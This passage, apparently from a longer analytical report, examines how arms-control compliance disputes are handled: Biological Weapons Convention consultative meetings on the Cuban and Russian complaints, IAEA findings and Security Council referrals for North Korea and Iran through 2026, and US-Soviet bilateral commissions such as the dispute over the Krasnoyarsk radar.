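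Members have since added a procedure at their review conferences, which they normally hold every five years. In 1980 they agreed that any member could request a consultative meeting, and they worked out the details in 1986 and 1991. The request goes to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which handle the treaty's formalities as its depositaries. According to CBRNe World's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), also by Zanders, the depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements and convene the formal meeting within 60 days of the request.

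A member can make the request without any other member's support. Nobody screens requests, and there is no penalty for abusive ones. The accused state should give a specific and timely answer, but members never set a deadline.

Members also exchange annual reports on relevant activities to build confidence. In 2022, 99 of the 184 members submitted one. No common body analyses the reports, so a member that notices a discrepancy has to raise it itself.

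### Cuba's complaint of 1997

Cuba made the first request for a formal meeting. On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying aircraft, on its way to destroy drug crops in Colombia, flew over Cuba with permission and released a visible cloud. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, in the province of Matanzas. Cuba said the insect had never occurred there before and accused the United States of biological warfare.

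The Americans replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner flying below and had used a smoke generator to show his position. They denied that his aircraft had released any liquid. Cuba rejected this in a technical report, which its UN mission sent to the secretary-general with its *Lettre datée du 26 juin 1997, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1997). Cuba requested a formal meeting four days after the letter's date.

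Cuba's evidence was mainly the timing, the route and the cloud. Its report, reprinted in the socialist newspaper The Militant, acknowledges that the insect had been spreading in parts of the Caribbean since 1985. The insect could therefore have reached Cuba without an aircraft.

Some governments also doubted that the treaty covered insects, since its text mentions only germs and toxins. They agreed to hear the complaint without settling that question. The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997, 56 days after the request, with the British ambassador Ian Soutar as chair. Cuba and the United States presented their cases on the first day. Cuba asked for an investigation, the United States opposed it, and the meeting did not order one.

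The members disagreed about whether they had finished. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some thought there had not been enough time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. As a compromise, members could send written observations, including from their technical experts, by 27 September. Soutar and his six vice-chairmen would then try to resolve the remaining issues and report by the end of the year.

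Twelve states sent observations, and Cuba and the United States responded to them. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed since the flight, which had taken place almost 14 months earlier.

Both sides left useful steps untried. CBRNe World points out that Cuba does not seem to have challenged the Americans to prove that the aircraft's spraying system could not spread insects or their eggs. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown which population they came from, though not how they reached Cuba. Cuba could also have sought an investigation by the UN secretary-general, who has a separate mandate to look into alleged uses of biological weapons, but it did not pursue the matter further.

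### Russia's complaint of 2022

The second request came during the war in Ukraine. The United States had spent years funding laboratories in former Soviet states, partly to keep dangerous germs secure and former weapons scientists in peaceful work. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said that documents captured there showed an illegal military programme. It took the charge to the Security Council three times by mid-May. Each time, UN officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they had no mandate or means to investigate.

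On 13 June Russia sent questions to Washington and demanded a reply within ten days, the time limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for legible copies, and promised a full response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting. According to Zanders, Russia does not appear to have consulted Ukraine.

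The meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, and continued in private from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, identifies four main allegations:

- an American patent described technology that could serve biological warfare
- Ukrainian laboratories kept germs that had little to do with the country's common diseases
- a Turkish-made drone could carry equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol
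- a Pentagon agency had funded the Ukrainian work in breach of the treaty

None of these would prove a violation on its own. A public health laboratory may have good reason to keep a rare germ, and military funding does not turn disease research into a weapons programme. Russia needed evidence that someone intended to make a weapon.

The United States and Ukraine answered with statements and technical presentations, arguing that the work was peaceful. The Americans added that much of it was the kind of cooperation Article X of the treaty encourages. Many of the papers that Russia called secret had been on public websites for years, including the site of the American embassy in Kyiv. Russia had also called the destruction of germs at the start of the invasion a cover-up, but Ukrainian scientists were following World Health Organization advice to prevent an accidental release.

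The quantity of material made the case hard to resolve. Russia's dossier grew to about 310 pages, and the participants published more than 70 working papers. While the United States and Ukraine responded to the questions they had received, Russia kept raising new ones. Answering a question that took minutes to write may require laboratory records and several experts. However much the other side explains, the accuser can still point to an unanswered question, much as Russia did with its counter-questions at the OPCW.

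A real weapons programme could leave hundreds of pages of evidence, so a long dossier isn't improper in itself. It becomes a tactic when the accuser keeps changing the list of questions or won't supply readable copies. The chair could limit speaking time and stop irrelevant remarks, but no rule required Russia to settle its questions in advance. On the first day of the September session, before the other members had given their views, the Russian delegation was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

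By Lentzos's count, 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight others, including China, Iran and Syria, supported the consultation or said questions remained, but only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty. Twelve states backed the procedure without taking sides, and 25 were silent. Fewer than half of the treaty's members attended.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) notes that members reached no consensus on the outcome. It also repeats, almost word for word, two sentences from 1997, one welcoming the two sides' efforts to clarify their positions and one confirming that the consultation followed the rules. Both sides could claim success. In *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Price (2022) said for the State Department that the American delegation had exposed Russian disinformation.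 The head of the Russian delegation said that the overwhelming majority of Russia's claims had gone unanswered.

### The Security Council vote

On 24 October Russia became the first state to invoke Article VI. It submitted a complaint and a draft resolution to create a commission of the Council's 15 members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission was to report by 30 November, 28 days after the vote, and the draft did not explain how the commission would work. Any visit to the laboratories would have needed Ukraine's consent. Russian forces had controlled some of the sites for months, so investigators could not have relied on what they found there.

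On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without the three votes against. Zanders reports that the elected members had agreed in advance to abstain to avoid showing divisions. Norway's deputy representative said her country abstained to avoid a bad precedent and protect future requests made in good faith (Heimerback 2022, in *SC*).

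The vote left open whether a permanent member can veto an investigation. Zanders argues that none can, because the vote concerned only setting up a commission, which is a procedural matter. The legal experts of at least one permanent member disagreed. The answer will matter if a state ever wins nine votes for an investigation that a permanent member opposes.

### Whether the meetings did any good

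In 1997 the procedure appears to have calmed a dispute between Cuba and the United States. Cuba got a hearing, the United States had to explain itself to other members, and neither country pursued the matter further. Zanders considered this a success in managing the conflict, though not in establishing the facts. Cuba may also have dropped the matter because it had little prospect of doing better in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

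The 2022 meeting also gave several elected members of the Council a reason to refuse an investigation without appearing to ignore the complaint. They explained after the vote that a state could not simply reuse evidence that had failed to convince another formal body. An article in Think Global Health praised the American and Ukrainian replies as a "historic effort at transparency" that protected the consultation mechanism. The main arguments from 2022 are public, whereas most of the papers from 1997 stayed confidential.

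The dispute continued at the review conference that began later in November, where Russia objected to any mention of the meeting or the Council vote in the final document. Other states blocked Russia's own proposals, and the conference ended without the usual review of how the treaty was working. In August 2023 Russia argued that its questions were still pending because the meeting had reached no consensus. It submitted more questions and said it could restart the procedure at any time if it obtained new evidence.

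Critics can therefore argue that the procedure rewards states for making accusations. Russia won very little support, but it got a week of meetings and can still claim that nobody answered its questions. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia did not want answers and mainly wanted to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive. Lentzos warns that nothing prevents Russia from making further requests that waste members' time.

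According to Zanders, a substantive conclusion needs consensus, so the accuser can block one that clears the accused, and the accused can block one that condemns it. The rules adopted in 2022 do allow a vote by special majority if 48 hours of further talks bring no agreement, but the meeting's report records no such vote. A vote might have rejected Russia's claims, but without investigators it would mostly have shown which governments each side had persuaded.

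The criticism is more convincing than the defense, because the outcome of both meetings depended on whether the accuser was willing to stop pursuing the accusation. The procedure is no better at exposing a real violation. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty, yet no member ever requested a formal meeting about it. If one had, the Soviet delegation could have denied everything and refused to agree to any finding. The meetings do let governments answer in detail and take a public position, which has some value when the accusation is weak.

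### Efforts to add verification

Soutar concluded in 1997 that the treaty needed an effective protocol as soon as possible. Members were then negotiating this additional agreement, but the talks collapsed in July 2001, after six and a half years. The United States rejected the draft because it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, 2001).

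The 2022 review conference returned to the subject by creating a working group on strengthening the treaty. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group was to meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, make all decisions by consensus, and preferably produce a result before the end of 2025. It missed that target and continued into 2026.

Most of the group's draft was ready by the end of its August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5 percent of it was marked green, for agreed, or yellow. The section on compliance and verification was almost complete, but the remaining work concerned what future discussions of verification might cover. The two new mechanisms the group was preparing deal with scientific developments and international cooperation, so neither would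 investigate a suspected violation.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic, but that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. The group had only five working days left, and opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the group adopts its report, members will still have to negotiate how verification would work, and the next review conference is not until 2027.

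## Nuclear safeguards: North Korea, Iran and referral to the Security Council

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the IAEA has permanent inspectors, and their reports can start a case without an accusation from a government. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons must each sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. They declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras.

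### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report to the Director General, who passes their report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut technical assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment, and the full membership can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. A state that makes its own nuclear fuel can withstand these penalties, so governments argue mainly over whether to report a violation to the Security Council.

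The Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. According to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an analysis of the procedure, the final steps can happen together or one after another. The Board has sometimes waited months after finding a violation before reporting it.

Most Board decisions need only a majority of the members present and voting, so, unlike in the OPCW's council, abstentions do not help the accused state.

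### Special inspections and the standard of proof

The Statute does not define non-compliance or specify how much evidence the Board needs. Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement adds a lower threshold. It allows the Board to report a state if the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board therefore does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb, or even that material is missing. A state can meet the threshold by withholding records or blocking inspectors.

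This rule suits a system of accounts, in which the state holds the records and has promised to show them. But it also makes it easy to misread a finding as proof of a violation, when it means only that the inspectors could not rule one out. The difference matters if another government is considering an attack. The accused state has little chance of appeal, because the standard agreement excludes findings under Article 19 from arbitration.

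If routine inspections leave doubts, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has never declared. The agency's staff make the request, so no rival government has to. The state must still agree to let inspectors in. If it refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it without waiting for any arbitration to finish. A further refusal can lead to a finding against the state.

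Special inspections are almost as rare as challenge inspections. Romania invited one in 1992, after its change of government, and the agency is known to have demanded one from an unwilling state only once. Findings of non-compliance are rare too. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six up to that year, concerning Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

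### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the plant in Yongbyon where North Korea had separated plutonium. Some plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch of fuel. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the results suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but they could not show whether it was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

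The United States supplied satellite images of two nearby sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. Waste from the undeclared operations could have shown how much plutonium they had produced. According to an IAEA chronology, IAEA Director General Hans Blix requested access to both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. When Blix showed the images to the Board, North Korea accused the agency of working with intelligence from a hostile country.

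The complaint was partly fair, since the other governments had no satellites of their own to check what the Americans had chosen to share. But the inspectors used the images only to decide where to look. The agency's own samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, and would have done so even if the United States had supplied nothing.

On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and then ignored the Board's deadline of 31 March. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council in the same resolution. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993) reproduces the text. The vote was 28 to 2, with four abstentions. The Independent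 reported that China and Libya voted against.

The Council did much less. On 8 April its president encouraged the agency to keep consulting North Korea. On 11 May the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution that urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and to comply, but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed it, abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

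North Korea continued to restrict inspections. On 21 March 1994 the Board found it "in further noncompliance" for blocking essential inspection work, according to *Completion of inspections urged*. In May North Korea began unloading its reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of its past plutonium production. The Board suspended most technical assistance in June, and North Korea quit the agency three days later.

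The United States prepared a proposal for sanctions and reviewed plans to bomb Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang reopened talks, and in October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. On 11 November, the Board authorised the agency to monitor the freeze (IAEA, 1996). But North Korea did not have to admit inspectors to the two waste sites until builders had completed a large part of the reactor project, and they never did.

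By postponing the question that had led to the finding of non-compliance, the deal kept the plutonium plants at Yongbyon shut for about eight years. The Security Council had achieved nothing comparable. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. In February 2003 Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

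### Iran and the delayed finding of 2005

An Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, in August 2002. By November 2003 the agency had documented breaches going back 18 years, including secret work on enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

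The Board deplored the breaches but avoided calling them "non-compliance", a finding that would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were persuading Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily, and a referral might have ended the talks. Iran restarted part of the programme in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and on 4 February 2006 it voted by 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions to report Iran.

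Most of the evidence was therefore almost two years old when the Board acted on it, but the state of the negotiations had changed. The delay allowed time for diplomacy, and Iran did stop enriching for part of that time. It also let Iran argue that the Western states used findings as a political weapon when talks went badly.

This time the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and later imposed sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of the provisions of the resolutions the Council adopted between 2006 and 2010. The sanctions remained, however, so the states negotiating with Iran could offer to lift them in return for concessions.

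### The dispute steps in the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and wider inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its negotiators wrote a dispute procedure with a time limit on every step:

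| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A joint commission of all the parties tries to settle the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days |
| The commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 days |
| The complaining state notifies the Security Council, which votes on keeping sanctions lifted | 30 days |

If the Council failed to adopt a resolution within those 30 days to keep the old sanctions lifted, they came back automatically, which diplomats called "snapback". A permanent member normally uses its veto to stop sanctions, but here any of the five could restore them by vetoing the resolution. Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted by themselves, because the resolution needed nine votes and no veto from the other three permanent members. As with challenge inspections, the process went ahead unless enough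 governments voted to stop it.

Disputes over access to undeclared sites had a separate limit of 24 days. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days, the commission had seven more to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the Western parties could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The procedure was slower than a challenge inspection, but the accused state could not extend it indefinitely.

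None of these rules helped when the United States, the strongest party, left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The agency had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year after the US withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but repeatedly extended its first step. When the United States tried to trigger snapback that August, almost all the other Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving.

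The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the right to restore sanctions was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China objected that the Europeans had not properly completed the earlier steps. On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

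The Council's 2015 resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to end ten years after the agreement's adoption. Iran told the Council that the resolution had therefore expired on 18 October 2025, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). Russia and China agree. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct enforcement, and in 2026 they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

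### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

By the time the sanctions returned, Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Board had made its second finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The case concerned man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board noted the IAEA's conclusion that three of these sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had stored leftover material or contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knew where it went next.

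The Board made three separate findings:

- Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over these places was non-compliance.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- The Director General's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

None of them states that Iran was building a bomb. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. He was also seriously concerned about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which no other state without nuclear weapons was producing.

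The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it time to cooperate, and expressed support for the talks then under way between the United States and Iran. Iran responded to the finding the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked on 13 June, one day after the finding and two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

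### The referral and the position in late 2026

Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and later allowed visits only to undamaged sites. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information on the uranium and the bombed plants, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 with further American and Israeli strikes. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to repeat the finding, but again did not say when it would report it, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows.

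It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. Compared with the earlier cases, this was a long wait:

| Case | Finding (for–against–abstaining) | Report to the Security Council | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 (28–2–4) | Same resolution | None |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) | Over four months |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) | Almost 15 months |

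Both findings against Iran and the referral of 2026 would have failed if the Board, like the OPCW's council, had needed two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes. The agency's voting rule allowed the Board to act with less support, but Iran's foreign ministry could then point out, as it did in September, that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support.

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the resolution argued that the Board was required to report, had repeatedly put off doing so to give Iran time, and had gained no cooperation in return. Their account of this requirement follows the Statute closely. But they leave out the strikes, which they or their close partners would have had to explain, since the United States was both a sponsor of the resolution and a party to the war.

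Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that Iran "has not been in non-compliance" and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came before them and concerned much older events. His argument is a better answer to the demand for access. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That week the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

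Iran has given no written account of its uranium, and danger to inspectors does not explain this. Before the first strikes it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick. Iran may fear that its enemies would use an accurate account as a list of targets, but it is still obliged to provide one.

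On 27 October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access, speaking at a meeting of the Security Council, where China and Russia could veto any new sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The two sides moved no closer in the following weeks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency as "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspectors. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

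Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By the end of November, its nuclear chief was insisting that the IAEA first condemn the US and Israeli strikes (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*).

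### Whether a finding restrains or licenses force

A Board finding gives no state legal permission to attack. The Statute mentions no military measures, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Israel said it was removing an imminent threat to its existence and cited intelligence that Iran was moving toward a weapon. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. Neither argument depends on the Board's finding. Iran calls the strikes aggression, and the Arms Control Association also considers the June 2025 strikes illegal.

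A finding could still make an attack easier to defend politically. Iranian officials accused Grossi and the Western governments of supplying Israel with a pretext, and the timing makes the suspicion understandable. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the first day of the attack that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to attack in April 2025. If that is true, the finding cannot have caused the decision to attack. It may have influenced the choice of day or softened the reaction abroad, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether it did either.

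The other cases do not suggest that findings of non-compliance lead to military attacks. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 without any such finding, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance only in 2011. North Korea received repeated findings and nobody attacked it, partly because its artillery could have devastated Seoul. Iran went 19 years between its first referral and the open bombing of its nuclear plants. The attackers' fear of a bomb and their chances of destroying the program at low risk explain this pattern better than the Board's actions.

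The evidence that referral restrains other governments from attacking is only slightly better. From 2006 to 2015 it gave governments that feared an Iranian bomb an alternative to war, first sanctions and then a negotiated agreement. Israel considered attacking during those years and held back, though American opposition was probably a stronger reason than the referral. In June 2025 the Board had a procedure under way and diplomats had scheduled a meeting, but neither prevented the attack on Iran. A procedure seems to delay an attack only while the potential attacker believes the procedure might work. The same condition would apply to the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which cites Iran as a precedent for its "protective actions", measures up to and including sabotage or military force.

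Force had a much clearer effect on the procedure. Until June 2025 inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium, though they could not explain the old particles. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but the agency then lost track of the material that worried it most. Iran now treats inspection as something to trade for security. According to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Najafi told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. Other governments may conclude that declaring a nuclear plant exposes it to attack, since the plants Iran had declared were the ones the bombers could find.

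## Two-party commissions between Washington and Moscow

Under the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, the two countries discussed suspected violations in joint commissions. Every decision needed both countries' agreement, and no third party could settle a dispute between them. By contrast, the IAEA's Board can find against a state by majority vote, even if that state disagrees.

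Washington and Moscow created their first two-party arms-control commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972 to oversee two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement restricted the launchers for such missiles. The 1987 treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) set up the Special Verification Commission. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

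### Powers and privacy

The first commission could consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a violation. The two sides could also volunteer information, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and discuss amendments. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and the commissioners could write to each other between sessions.

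The later commissions, under the INF Treaty and New START, had similar tasks of resolving compliance questions and agreeing on measures to make their treaties work better. Either side could ask for a meeting of the INF commission, while New START's had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Both treaties had their own inspection rules, but none of the three commissions could find a violation or impose a penalty if one side objected.

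The first commission's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this rule at a closed Senate hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces. He thought privacy made the exchanges candid, though he admitted it clashed with the American preference for openness. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared that the agreements were collapsing.

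Graybeal also wanted to keep the Soviet Union unsure how much American intelligence could detect, because he thought the uncertainty deterred cheating. This gave the United States a reason to withhold evidence even from the officials it was trying to persuade.

### Silos and shelters

The Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the United States determined that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the agreement. The Soviet Union replied that they were hardened control posts from which crews would launch missiles in other silos. The two sides discussed the matter in 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence kept watching the sites. The new information supported the Soviet answer, and the United States closed the question in early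 1977.

The Soviet Union also complained that American crews modernising Minuteman missile silos had begun covering them with prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, for up to four weeks at a time. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but they also blocked Soviet satellites' view of the work. The United States almost halved the shelters' size in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The two governments then banned such shelters in the SALT II treaty.

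The commission had less success with the SS-19, a new Soviet missile. The Interim Agreement barred converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States had announced its own definition, but the Soviet Union refused to accept it. When the SS-19 turned out to be much larger than the missile it replaced, the Americans raised the matter, although they conceded that it was not a violation. The commission postponed the discussion, and the SALT II negotiators eventually agreed on a definition by weight. Graybeal concluded that one side's statement of what a treaty means does not bind the other.

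### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors against incoming warheads. Such radars take years to build, so the rule also gave each side warning that the other might be preparing a nationwide defense.

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985)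 describes the exchange from a leaked secret report.

Starodubov's answer used a real gap in the ABM Treaty. Its negotiators had exempted radars that track objects in outer space from some of the treaty's limits, but they had not agreed on how to tell them from early-warning radars. Ellis replied that this radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and filled an obvious hole in their coverage. He also said it could not follow Soviet crewed spacecraft into orbit or back to the ground from its position.

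The private exchange went no further, and the Reagan administration made the accusation in public reports to Congress. In December 1986 a British minister told Parliament that the Americans had raised the issue of the radar "on various occasions" without getting a satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986).

Six days later, Katayev (1986), who worked on defense for the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The CIA had reached a less alarming view of the radar's purpose than many American critics. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), a secret CIA report of June 1986 concluded that the radar was meant for early warning, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The United States was therefore right about the violation, but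 the radar was weak evidence of a plan for a nationwide missile defense.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let members of Congress visit and photograph the site. The next month its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year, but Shultz insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle what it had built.

Soviet ministers still hoped to get something in return. Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) suggested two trades in a memo to the party leadership, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The United States could freeze work on its radar at Fylingdales in England and agree to talks about its radars abroad, or both countries could promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The complaint about American radars had some basis. The treaty restricted new early-warning radars outside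 national territory, and the United States argued that it was only modernising old ones at Fylingdales and at Thule in Greenland.

By July 1988 Moscow was publicly offering to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in return for an American commitment to the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports. A formal review of the treaty ended in disagreement over the radar the following month.

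In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, the American diplomat Ifft (1988) reported during the deadlock that a Soviet colleague had privately called the radar "a stupid mistake" but wanted a solution that did not humiliate Gorbachev. Ifft replied that the United States could not appear to give anything in return for the correction of a violation. He advised Washington to offer "a small fig leaf": a joint statement praising the treaty and agreed criteria for telling the two kinds of radar apart.

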